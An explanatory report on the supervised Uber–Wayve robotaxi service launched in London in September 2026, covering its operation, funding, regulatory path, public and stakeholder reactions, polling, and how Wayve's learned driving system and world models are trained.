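# Uber and Wayve's robotaxi service in London

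## The London service and the companies behind it

On 3 September 2026 the American ride-hailing company Uber began offering Londoners rides in self-driving cars. The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es running software from Wayve, a London-based company. A trained driver with a minicab licence sits behind the wheel of each car, watches the road and takes control if the software cannot cope. The fleet has only 15 cars, in a city with more than 120,000 taxi and minicab drivers. London is the second European city where Uber offers such rides, after Zagreb, according to the Reuters report *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (Sandle, 2026).

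A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving, with or without a person on board to supervise. On a supervised ride, a safety operator (many reports say "safety driver") watches from the driver's seat and can take over. On a driverless ride, nobody in the car is responsible for driving it. News reports use these terms loosely. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), a New York Times account of the launch that ran in The Irish Times, describes only cars that had a driver. All of the rides that Uber and Wayve launched in London are supervised. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers driverless rides in 14 American cities, according to an Associated Press count in Newsday (2026).

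Engineers also grade the driving system on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system sounds an alert. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as a defined area, and needs no human to take over. The level describes what the system is designed to do, while "supervised" and "driverless" describe how a company runs a particular ride, so a car designed for Level 4 can still be used for supervised rides. Uber and Wayve presented their London project in 2025 as a trial of Level 4 cars, but the rides passengers could book in September 2026 were supervised.

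### From request to drop-off

Passengers request an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort in the Uber app and see a fare up front. They cannot order a Wayve car specifically, but Uber may match them with one if it is free. They can accept the match or switch to a conventional car with a human driver at any point before the Wayve car arrives, according to Uber's launch notice (2026). Opting in under "Ride Preferences" in the app's settings raises the chance of a match but does not guarantee one.

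When the car arrives, passengers unlock its doors with the app. They can then start the trip from the app or from a touchscreen in the cabin, which works in 64 languages and shows the path the software plans to take, according to the joint launch release from Wayve (2026) and Uber.

The safety operator stays in the driver's seat throughout the ride. Journalists took demonstration rides on 1 September, two days before the launch. The Irish Times carried a report of a ride past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament, during which the operator's hands rested on his lap through pedestrian crossings and construction zones. *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, a report by the French news agency AFP published by Naharnet, describes another ride, on which the operator briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben.

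A Wayve ride costs the same as the ordinary Uber ride it replaces. AFP reported that fares would "initially" be the same, so the companies could change them later. Newsday reported that the app does not prompt passengers to tip at the end of the trip, even though a licensed driver sits in the car throughout.

Passengers can travel anywhere in London except to or from the airports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Greater London covers roughly 1,570 square kilometres, so even with the entire fleet on the road there would be only about one Wayve car for every 100 square kilometres. With so few cars, most people who request an UberX will not be offered a Wayve car.

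### Fifteen cars and 140,000 sign-ups

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the capital's taxis and minicabs, approved up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to the London Assembly's transport committee, whose account appears in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Uber executives described the size of the fleet differently. Sarfraz Maredia, its head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press that the service would start with under 20 vehicles, which is consistent with TfL's limit. Wendy Lee, its head of product, told AFP that the number would be "in the order of dozens to start". That exceeds the limit, unless she had a later stage in mind, and Uber would need more licences from TfL before it could run that many cars.

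Uber opened an interest list for the service in June 2026. *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) reported that, by early August, Uber was saying 100,000 people had signed up. At the launch on 3 September, the companies put the number at more than 140,000.

The two figures may not count the same thing. Ingham's 100,000 had signed up to express interest, while Nordqvist describes the 140,000 as people who had chosen the app setting that improves their odds of getting a Wayve car, so part of the increase could reflect a change in what Uber was counting. The sign-ups are better evidence of curiosity than of demand, because signing up is free, takes a moment and commits nobody to getting into the car. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) nevertheless took them as proof of demand. The share of passengers who accept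 a Wayve car when Uber offers one would be a better measure. Even so, there were more than 9,000 sign-ups for each car on the road, and a shortage of cars will limit this service long before a shortage of willing passengers does.

### Who does what

Each ride involves three companies. Ford makes the car. Wayve supplies the driving software, sold as AI Driver, which learned to drive from data instead of following hand-written rules and a detailed map. The software relies on sensors around the vehicle, which Ingham says include small radar units and camera pods on the roof and mirrors. Uber provides the app and the customers, handles payments and matches riders to cars. It also designed the experience inside the cabin.

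Under the partnership, Uber owns and operates the fleet. In its usual business, drivers supply their own cars and pay to run them, but here Uber is responsible for buying, charging, cleaning and repairing the robotaxis. The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* reported the same division of labour in June 2026. The arrangement lets Wayve remain a software company. Wayve argues that working through carmakers and ride-hailing platforms lets it expand with less capital than a company that builds and runs its own fleet.

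Both companies also work with other partners. Wayve licenses its software to carmakers and expects cars with it to go on sale to the public from 2027, at first in a "hands-off" form that the driver must still supervise. Uber works with more than 30 autonomous-vehicle companies across passenger transport, delivery and freight, so it can put another company's cars on its app if Wayve's software disappoints. It aims to offer autonomous trips in as many as 15 cities by the end of 2026.

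### How the service came about

Wayve was founded in 2017 and has trained its software on London's roads since 2018. Its co-founder and chief executive, Alex Kendall, studied at Cambridge. Uber invested in Wayve in August 2024 through an extension of the company's previously announced $1.05 billion funding round, as AutoTechInsight reported at the time in *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech*. The two companies also agreed in 2024 to work over several years on putting Wayve's software into vehicles on Uber's platform.

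On 10 June 2025, the companies added London to their plan, announcing that they would develop and launch public-road trials of "Level 4 (L4) fully autonomous vehicles" there, according to a release republished by GuruFocus as *Wayve and Uber Partner to Launch L4 Autonomy Trials in the UK* (2025). The same day, the British government announced that it would let companies run commercial trials with no human in the car, and that the public would be able to book such rides from spring 2026. Uber's service would begin with a person in the driver's seat and later become driverless, according to an AFP report published by Fortune as *Uber to launch self-driving taxis in London* (2025).

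The public service had not launched by the end of spring 2026. In June, when Uber opened its interest list, Wayve vice-president Kaity Fischer said the companies were ready and "just waiting for a couple last approvals" (*Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*). Wayve confirmed that a licensed operator would be behind the wheel at launch. Driverless operation would follow "in the future", but no date was given.

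In early August, TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs. These were the last licences missing under what Ingham calls London's "triple lock", which requires a minicab's operator, driver and vehicle all to be licensed by the same authority. Uber said at the time that some people on its list would get rides later in the summer, before the full launch. The public service opened about four weeks after TfL licensed the cars.

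The service therefore started some months later than the government had suggested and did not use the legal route the government had created. A minicab licence requires a licensed driver in the car, however well the software performs. To remove that driver, the companies need a separate national permit, and TfL must consent to it. When the service opened, neither Uber nor Wayve would give a date for driverless rides.

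### Uber's money in Wayve

Uber is both a partner and an investor in Wayve, and reports differ on the size of Wayve's February 2026 funding round. Korosec (2026), in *Self-driving tech startup Wayve raises $1.2B from Nvidia, Uber, and three automakers*, reported a $1.2 billion round, with another $300 million from Uber that could bring the total to $1.5 billion. Coulter (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft and SoftBank back self-driving startup Wayve in $1.5bn round*, reported a $1.5 billion round plus $300 million from Uber, which would total $1.8 billion.

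Wayve's statement of 25 February supports Korosec's account. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of the new investors, published it in full as *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* (2026). Wayve reports that it closed a $1.2 billion Series D investment round in which Uber took part. Uber will then invest further "milestone-based capital", which Wayve includes in a broader total of $1.5 billion. The confusion probably began with Wayve's headline and with Kendall, who spoke of "$1.5 billion secured". "Secured" overstates the status of the last $300 million, because Uber pays it only as Wayve meets agreed targets. According to Korosec, those targets concern the deployment of robotaxis, starting in London.

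The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, including the new money. The venture capital firms Eclipse and Balderton led it with SoftBank's Vision Fund 2. Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also invested. The chip companies AMD and Arm, and Qualcomm's venture arm, later added $60 million, as AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures $60 million from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures* reported.

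Uber very likely holds a minority stake in Wayve, but the exact size is harder to establish. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Uber, confirmed that Uber invested in the Series D and will add the milestone money, but neither Cooley nor Wayve gives the size of the holding. The $300 million in milestone money is about 3.5 per cent of Wayve's $8.6 billion valuation, but Wayve does not specify what Uber will receive for it, and Uber already held shares from 2024 and from the February round. The conditional payments matter more for London than the exact percentage, because Wayve earns money by getting robotaxis onto the road. Uber, as a shareholder, gains if Wayve's value rises. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to present the London service as a success, which is relevant when reading their descriptions of it.

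### Rivals, and the months since the launch

Two competitors were preparing London services when Uber and Wayve opened theirs. Waymo was testing cars in the city without passengers. The Next Web reported in June that Waymo planned to launch by the third quarter of 2026. In September Waymo told AFP that it intended to carry passengers, with nobody behind the wheel, by the end of the year if the government approved. The Chinese technology company Baidu was running early tests with Freenow, a European division of Uber's American rival Lyft, and Lyft aimed to launch in 2027. Uber and Wayve plan to expand next to Tokyo, where they are working with Nissan, and then to ten more cities.

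The London service seems to have changed little during the autumn. There appears to have been no public announcement between October and early December 2026 of a larger fleet, airport access for Wayve cars or the number of rides given. Uber updated its worldwide targets when it published its quarterly results on 4 November. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), which gives no separate figure for London. These totals may exclude the 15 Mach-Es in London, which have safety operators, because Khosrowshahi was counting "fully autonomous" vehicles.

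## How companies, public bodies, drivers and Londoners see the launch

People disagree mainly about what should follow the London service. Few of the objections concern the 15 cars themselves, which have licensed drivers and make up a tiny part of the city's traffic. Uber, Wayve and the transport secretary regard a small supervised service as a responsible step towards something safer and more widely available. The London Assembly's transport committee accepts that driverless cars may come, but wants better evidence first and more control for the city. Cab drivers, the GMB union and some writers are more hostile, for reasons that sometimes conflict.

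### The case for starting small

Neither company presented the September launch as the finished product. Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, called it "one milestone in a continuing long journey", according to The Irish Times. Wayve planned to keep a person behind the wheel at first, while it continued to demonstrate the technology's reliability, according to Asian Voice's *London set for world's first commercial driverless taxi* (2026). This lets the companies gain experience with passengers on public streets without asking anyone to trust the software before it has proved reliable.

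Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the New York Times that public acceptance would depend on the companies "proving that it's safe and proving that it's reliable". He also thinks robotaxis could become an important new part of the transport system. He did not say when the operators might leave the cars, only that the approval process "is still playing out", according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

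Wayve's Kendall said London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). If so, Wayve has an obvious reason to begin with a driver on board.

Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, welcomed the cars as "a large milestone for the future of transport in London". Keir Starmer's government backed the industry, but his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, had taken no public position by the time of the launch. Burnham's team seems to have been uneasy about the pace of the rollout, according to the OnLondon columnist Charles Wright (2026) in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

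In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at the university's manufacturing group, makes the fullest argument for a gradual rollout. He argues that regulators can only regulate what they already understand, and that they come to understand a technology like this by watching it in use. A supervised service, he says, lets them do this under controlled conditions while operators learn the peculiarities of the city. He had told the transport committee in June that "no one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology".

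Khastgir also argues that a supervised service can build trust. He says his group has experimental evidence that riding in an autonomous vehicle does more than anything else to build confidence in it. A supervised service gives people that experience before they have to accept an empty driver's seat. He expects human-driven and autonomous vehicles to share the roads for the foreseeable future, and his support for a gradual rollout does not commit him to a date for removing the operators.

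Business groups are more concerned about delay. BusinessLDN, which represents large employers in the capital, wants a "clear, proportionate and predictable" route to market, with published criteria and indicative timetables for decisions. Its June evidence, *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation* (Richardson, 2026), warns that operators may otherwise take their investment to other cities. The group expects robotaxis to help shift workers, late-night travellers and people in outer London who live far from a station. The technology trade body techUK adds that companies have tested self-driving vehicles in London since 2017 without a serious incident.

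BusinessLDN still wants conditions on the launch. It supports strong controls on empty driving, compulsory data sharing with the authorities, verifiable accessibility standards and even more dynamic road pricing. Many of these demands would be consistent with the transport committee's report. The two differ more on whether London should embrace autonomous vehicles at all. BusinessLDN calls them "inevitable" and asks how London should embrace them, while the committee has not yet accepted that the city should do so.

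### The committee's terms

The London Assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. Its transport committee can question TfL, take evidence and make recommendations, but cannot license or ban cars. The committee spent several months in 2026 investigating robotaxis, and heard from operators, drivers' representatives, officials and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. In October it concluded that it had not heard enough evidence that London should welcome these services.

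In her foreword to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the chair, Caroline Russell, describes London's roads as old, idiosyncratic and crowded, and as places where people live and work as well as travel. A car that is convenient for its passenger may still hold up a bus or block a junction. The committee therefore wants London to decide which transport problems it needs to solve and then ask whether driverless vehicles would help, instead of starting with the service the companies offer.

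The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London. Witnesses described cars that hesitated or manoeuvred unexpectedly, and poor coordination with emergency services. The operators did not convince the committee that they could protect a lone passenger who was assaulted or taken ill. The vehicles on trial cannot take wheelchairs. The committee thinks TfL should be very careful about consenting to driverless rides until TfL and the companies have dealt with these problems. It also wants the government to give TfL more of the power to decide.

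In June Russell and other Assembly members took a 15-minute ride in a Wayve car in Islington, which she found smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026), a report in a trade paper for taxi and minicab drivers. She praised the car for keeping to speed limits, leaving cyclists enough room and watching for pedestrians. Her concern was the business model rather than the technology, because a fleet of commercial taxis might put drivers out of work and add to congestion. She was more enthusiastic about Oslo, where autonomous vehicles serve areas with little public transport and take people to rail and bus hubs. She said that could be a "huge opportunity" in outer London.

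When TfL licensed the supervised cars in August, Russell called the decision "not entirely unexpected" in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). In the same statement, she said she would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage, because the committee still had many questions about safeguarding passengers.

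Other Assembly members emphasised different concerns. Bassam Mahfouz stressed the livelihoods of taxi and minicab drivers. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, wants to understand the effects on congestion and safety before London agrees to anything. "We must not be afraid to say no to robocabs", she said, if London cannot make sure that they meet everyone's needs.

### TfL and the mayor

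TfL has been more guarded than either the companies or the committee. It licensed the 15 cars without endorsing driverless rides. At the launch it promised to "closely monitor" the robotaxis and to "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised". In June a spokesperson had told the trade press that any rollout must fit the Mayor's Transport Strategy, including Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on London's roads by 2041. TfL has good reason not to take a public position, because it must eventually decide whether to consent to driverless services.

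Some people in the industry see this caution as obstruction. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delays by refusing to produce the guidelines that companies needed. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) disputed that account after talking to current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers. He blamed infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall.

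Sadiq Khan, the mayor, has avoided taking a side. He told Assembly members in 2026 that the technology was a major opportunity and a challenge for London, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. In a written answer published in December 2025, he said there was no real evidence yet of how automated services would affect taxi use, but acknowledged that they could take trips from taxis and minicabs. He promised to work with the taxi trade and unions to minimise the harm to jobs, as Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade* reported.

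### Drivers, their union and the sceptics

Black-cab drivers, who can pick up passengers in the street, must pass "the Knowledge", a test for which they memorise the streets across more than 100 square miles of the city. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Steven McNamara, general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, had called self-driving taxis "a solution looking for a problem". He was questioning whether London needs the cars, however well they drive.

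Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told the New York Times he doubts that robotaxis can drive well enough. He said that about two weeks earlier he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge, where two autonomous vehicles had come face to face on a one-lane road. Neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. He did not say whose cars they were. Farrelly thinks robotaxis will probably work in some big American cities but cannot see them working in London, where he expects them to be "a novelty", and he is not much worried about his own job.

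Other cab drivers are less calm. In late 2025, as Waymo prepared to enter the market, they warned that they might be "run off the road" and asked for protection. The number of black-cab drivers in London had fallen by about 35 per cent, from 22,810 in 2014 to 14,800 in 2024, before any robotaxi carried a paying passenger there.

The GMB, which represents minicab drivers among other workers, takes the technology's prospects more seriously. In August it called the licensing of the Wayve cars a "worrying development". Two months later, in *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, GMB London welcomed the committee's report. The union is asking for a "just transition" rather than a ban, with retraining and new jobs for drivers who lose work, and wants the Department for Transport and TfL to start planning this before driverless cars arrive. Its regional organiser, Matthew Wright,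 also argued that disabled passengers often depend on help and reassurance that only a human driver can give.

The broadest criticism comes from Wolmar (2026), a transport journalist who has doubted driverless cars for years and wrote a book against them. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, he predicts that they will prove unworkable in crowded European capitals. He calls his main example the Holborn problem, after the Underground station where hundreds of people cross the nearby roads all day. A car that always gives way to pedestrians would never get through. A human driver edges forward until people let the car pass, but a robotaxi that did the same might frighten pedestrians or hit one. He adds that Londoners may play pranks on the cars, such as standing in front of them.

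Wolmar also objects to the companies measuring safety by collisions avoided, which he considers far too narrow. He argues that if robotaxis draw people away from buses and trains, those people will face a greater risk of an accident, even in a well-driven car, and the roads will be more congested. He is equally scornful of Alexander's claim that driverless cars will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade, when thousands of drivers would presumably lose theirs. He likes the committee's report and wants ministers to read it, though he has largely made up his mind on questions where the committee asks for better evidence.

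Kersley makes a narrower complaint, that the companies oversold what they had. He described their launch party in Westminster, with models in white racing suits and a celebrity DJ, and early invitations that promised the city's first "autonomous rides", although the cars had drivers in them. He counted 12 robotaxis on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Other reporters gave the number as 15, TfL's limit, so perhaps not all of the cars were in service that night.

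Some of these objections conflict. The GMB has less to fear if the cars cannot get past Holborn station, because they will not replace many drivers, but Farrelly is wrong to call them a novelty if they can replace thousands. McNamara's and Kersley's objections could hold in either case.

### Inside the car and behind it

People who rode in the cars before the launch mostly had little to report. Russell was bored, and little happened on the journalists' demonstration rides on 1 September apart from one brief takeover. The operator on the New York Times's ride could rest his hands in his lap, but an Associated Press photograph from the same day shows an operator with his hands held ready to intervene.

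However, these were short rides for guests, and a route past Parliament on a Tuesday is a small sample of London driving. Published accounts from people who ordered an UberX and got a robotaxi would be more useful, but they are much harder to find.

The people who were unimpressed tended to be outside the autonomous cars. Farrelly was stuck in a traffic jam. Wolmar was cycling when he overtook one that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. Both men were already sceptics, and two anecdotes cannot show how often this happens. Even so, Russell and Wolmar may have seen the same behaviour from different positions. A very cautious car gives its passenger a smooth ride but can infuriate the people behind it, whose frustration passenger ratings will not measure.

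### What Londoners told YouGov

The best evidence on public opinion in London is a YouGov survey for the Greater London Authority and the Assembly, which the GLA published as *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults living in London online between 12 and 19 June and weighted the results to represent all adults in the city. When asked whether they supported or opposed "in principle" the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London, 42 per cent were opposed, 29 per cent were in favour, and 29 per cent had no view either way or did not know.

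With a sample of this size, each figure could be out by about three percentage points by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point lead for opposition. Opponents also held stronger views, with 23 per cent of respondents strongly opposed and only 7 per cent strongly in favour. When YouGov asked how likely people were to use such a vehicle, 29 per cent said very or fairly likely, while 39 per cent said very unlikely. Only 17 per cent would trust the companies a great deal or a fair amount with their personal data.

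YouGov also let people choose up to three concerns from a list:

| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure or technical problems | 39% |
| Absence of a human driver | 28% |
| New technology, not fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Cybersecurity or hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy and personal data | 7% |
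| Increased congestion | 6% |

Londoners worry most about whether the cars will cope. Congestion, one of the committee's main concerns, comes last in this table. Few people have any reason to think about how thousands of robotaxis would affect a bus route, and respondents had only three choices, so safety left less room for other concerns. The low ranking therefore doesn't show that the committee is wrong about traffic, but it does mean that Russell cannot count on the public to share her priorities. Men, people aged 35 to 49 and people in inner London were among those more likely to support the vehicles. Support is lower in the outer boroughs, where Russell sees the best use for them.

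In the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" and urged the Department for Transport and TfL to take it seriously. Wright read the result as a sign that Londoners support the committee's approach, but YouGov did not ask about that. Views on robotaxis may not show which conditions people want, since someone opposed in principle might reject them on any conditions and a supporter might welcome strict ones.

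YouGov also ran the survey about 11 weeks before anyone in London could book a ride, so most people were judging something they had never seen. The question was about "driverless taxis", but the cars that arrived in September had drivers, so the 28 per cent who worried about the absence of a human driver might feel differently about them. The results are a better guide to the driverless service Uber and Wayve eventually want to run than to the one they launched.

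These figures are compatible with the more than 140,000 people who had signed up for Uber's service by the launch. The sign-ups equal about 1.5 per cent of London's more than nine million inhabitants, while 29 per cent of the city's adults would be around two million people. An opt-in list counts only those who are keen, so it cannot show whether the city wants the cars. It would look much the same whether 42 per cent or 70 per cent of everybody else objected. The market-research firm Kadence warned operators that numbers gathered before the launch could mislead them in either direction.

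Other polls also show a wary public. Richardson, who argues for the cars, cited a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 79 per cent of Britons had little or no trust in driverless taxis and 85 per cent would rather have a human driver. In more recent polling, 73 per cent of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, making them the most wary of eight nationalities, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. The questions differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that people are warming to the idea. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are also uncomfortable with the cars, but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

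The polls differ on how much job losses worry people. Britons fear job losses most, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), published in November, but job losses came sixth in the June survey of Londoners. National and London opinion may differ, or the pollsters may have asked about different things. Someone thinking about getting into a car worries about crashing, but may worry about jobs when thinking about the country.

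If Khastgir is right about first-hand experience, opinion should improve as people ride, but the present fleet is too small to give many people that experience. If each of the 15 cars gave 20 rides a day for the whole year of TfL's approval, that would make about 110,000 rides, or one for every 80 or so Londoners. Many of those rides would go to people who had signed up because they already liked the idea. For now, most Londoners will form their views from the news and from what they see on the road.

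### The questions in dispute

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could settle them:

- Can the software handle narrow streets, roadworks and crowds without blocking the road? Wayve is betting that it can, and Wolmar and Farrelly think it cannot.
- How much do rides with a safety operator reveal about rides without one? Khastgir expects to learn a great deal from them.
- Would driverless cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do? Supporters point to lower crash rates. Sceptics reply that the comparisons are not like for like and that the cars have not driven enough miles, as the London Assembly noted when it opened its inquiry into safety.
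- How many drivers would lose work, how much traffic would the cars add, and would disabled passengers gain or lose?

Others are political, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts:

- Should ministers or TfL decide when the operators can leave the cars, and who should be able to withdraw permission afterwards?
- Must the companies show that London needs their service, as the committee and McNamara would like, or is it enough to show that the service is safe?
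- Should planning for drivers who may lose work begin before driverless cars arrive, as the GMB urges, and who should pay for the help they get?

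## How Wayve's learned driving system works and whether it suits London

Most early self-driving cars divided driving into separate tasks. Perception software used readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify and locate nearby objects, such as a cyclist ten metres ahead. Prediction software estimated where each object would go over the next few seconds. Planning software chose a path, largely by following rules that programmers had written, and control software steered, accelerated and braked to follow it. Many of these systems also relied on an HD map, a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signals made in advance, so the car did not have to work out each junction's layout as it arrived.

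This modular design makes faults easier to trace. If a car passes too close to a cyclist, engineers can check whether the perception software missed the cyclist, the prediction was wrong or the planner left too little room. However, each module passes on only a summary of what it received. If a pedestrian glances over her shoulder before stepping off the kerb, the planner may receive only a box with her position and speed.

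Modular systems are also hard to move to new places. Dickmann (2025), in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, writes that part of the engineering and safety work had to be restarted for every new region and every new version of a vehicle. Dickmann, an independent engineer, took part in Mercedes-Benz's automated "Bertha" drive in 2013, so he is partly describing the limits of his own earlier work.

Wayve instead uses end-to-end learned driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a planned path without hand-written rules in between. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Kendall recalls hundreds of meetings in which people from the industry told him that the approach would be unsafe or impossible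 to interpret.

The industry has since moved towards Kendall's view. By 2024–25, end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems on measures of performance and passenger comfort, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a technical review. These measures don't show which design is safer. Kendall also accepts that the distinction between the two designs is now too simple, because every serious company uses learned networks somewhere in its system.

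### From the cameras to the steering wheel

In its launch release, Wayve mentions only "surround sensors" on the London cars. Dickmann rode in a similar Mustang Mach-E around Leonberg, near Stuttgart, in December 2025. It had cameras covering every direction, a radar at the front, no lidar, and an Nvidia-based computer under the boot floor. Tech Brew (2025) found six cameras and one front radar on a prototype in Detroit. The London cars probably carry more sensors, since Ingham described several radar units on them in August.

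Wayve says the sensors on its test Fords cost between $1,000 and $2,000, while outside estimates for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. The comparison makes Wayve look better than it should, because its test cars have a person on board to catch mistakes and Waymo's driverless cars do not. According to a briefing from the Mexican university UDLAP, Wayve would probably need more sensors for safe full autonomy.

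The sensor data goes to a computer in the car, which runs the entire driving system, according to Wayve's February funding statement, published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The car therefore does not need a data centre to choose each manoeuvre. *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, an article in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine Ingenia, describes a network that must process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second.

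The network also needs to know the passenger's route, because camera images of a crossroads cannot show whether to turn left or right, and recordings of human drivers include both turns. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) gave the network a route command, such as "turn left", along with the images, and tested this method in simulation and on a small robotic truck. Wayve later used the same idea on public roads, and the London cars must receive some form of route from the trip the passenger books.

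The network then plans a path, which passengers can see on the screen in the cabin. The car steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the path, and the network plans again using fresh sensor data. At ten plans a second, a car travelling at 20 miles an hour moves about 90 centimetres between plans, so a single poor plan need not cause harm if the next one is better.

Wayve's system also produces a live picture of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Shirouzu calls this picture a "safety map" in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, but it is unrelated to an HD map. It is less clear whether separate software can reject a path that the main network proposes, or whether one network produces both the path and the check. This matters because a check that relies on the same network might miss a cyclist that the network also missed when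 it proposed the path.

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve cannot "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that the design itself must be safe. But he thinks attaching a rules-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds". In the London cars, the safety operator is the final check.

Wayve has published papers on its early driving networks and its simulators, but apparently no comparable account of the network in the London cars. Outsiders do not know how large that network is, how much of its training data comes from London, or how often it makes mistakes. The older papers describe the method's origins but should not be read as a specification of the current service.

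### Learning from drivers and corrections

Wayve's first well-known experiment, described in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), used reinforcement learning rather than copying people. In reinforcement learning, a network adjusts itself by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Here the reward was the distance the car covered before its safety driver took control. Starting from random settings and using images from one camera, the network learned to follow a lane within a handful of attempts. Following a lane is a small part of driving, but the experiment showed that takeovers could help to train a car.

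Wayve's researchers then turned to imitation, in which the network receives recorded sensor data and adjusts its values until its output resembles what the human driver did. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019) reports 35 kilometres of tests on public roads, in which a learned network drove the car along a set route through busy streets and could handle simple traffic-following. Ingenia reports that Wayve's early system could drive around the block and respond to traffic lights after training on less than 40 hours of recordings that employees had made around Cambridge.

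Wayve now trains on tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Much of it comes from Wayve's own drivers, and some from Asda, Ocado and DPD delivery vans. Kendall also mentions dashcams, carmakers and other fleets. Most driving is uneventful, so another million hours of it may improve the network little. Wayve therefore uses software to group similar scenes and pick out unusual ones, and looks for situations where its system performs badly. It gives these more attention in the next round of training, then tests the new version in simulation and puts it back on the road.

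Takeovers by safety operators are particularly useful for training the software. Recordings of competent drivers seldom show a car drifting towards a kerb, so they provide few examples of how to recover. A recording of a takeover shows what went wrong and how the operator responded. The London service should give Wayve many such examples, but the company has not explained how it uses them or how much they improve the system.

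### Streets that a computer generates

Some situations are too dangerous to stage and happen too rarely for a developer to wait for them on the road. In the United States, drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064 per cent of crashes involve hitting a tree, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 836 million miles for each collision with a tree.

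Wayve uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and what the car's cameras would record. The first one it put on the road, in 2018, had about 100,000 adjustable values and simulated an image only 30 pixels by 3. *GAIA-1* (2023) described a much larger model that could generate driving video and show other road users reacting to the car.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how Wayve builds such a model. The researchers trained the model on about 25 million two-second clips, or nearly 14,000 hours of driving, from Britain, the United States and Germany. Software first compresses the video into a code with 384 times fewer numbers. During training, the researchers mix random noise into the code for a clip, often leaving its opening intact, and train the model to recover the original code. They also give the model information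 such as the car's speed and steering, the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users.

To generate a new scene, the model starts with noise and removes it in 50 steps, while this information guides the result. Software then turns the code back into video for up to five cameras. Engineers can use this in several ways:

- They can start with a real recording and change the steering. In one example, the car veers into oncoming traffic and an approaching vehicle swerves to avoid it.
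- They can place boxes in the scene where other vehicles should be, and so make one of them brake suddenly or speed through a junction.
- They can turn a sunny drive into a snowy one while the car makes the same movements.

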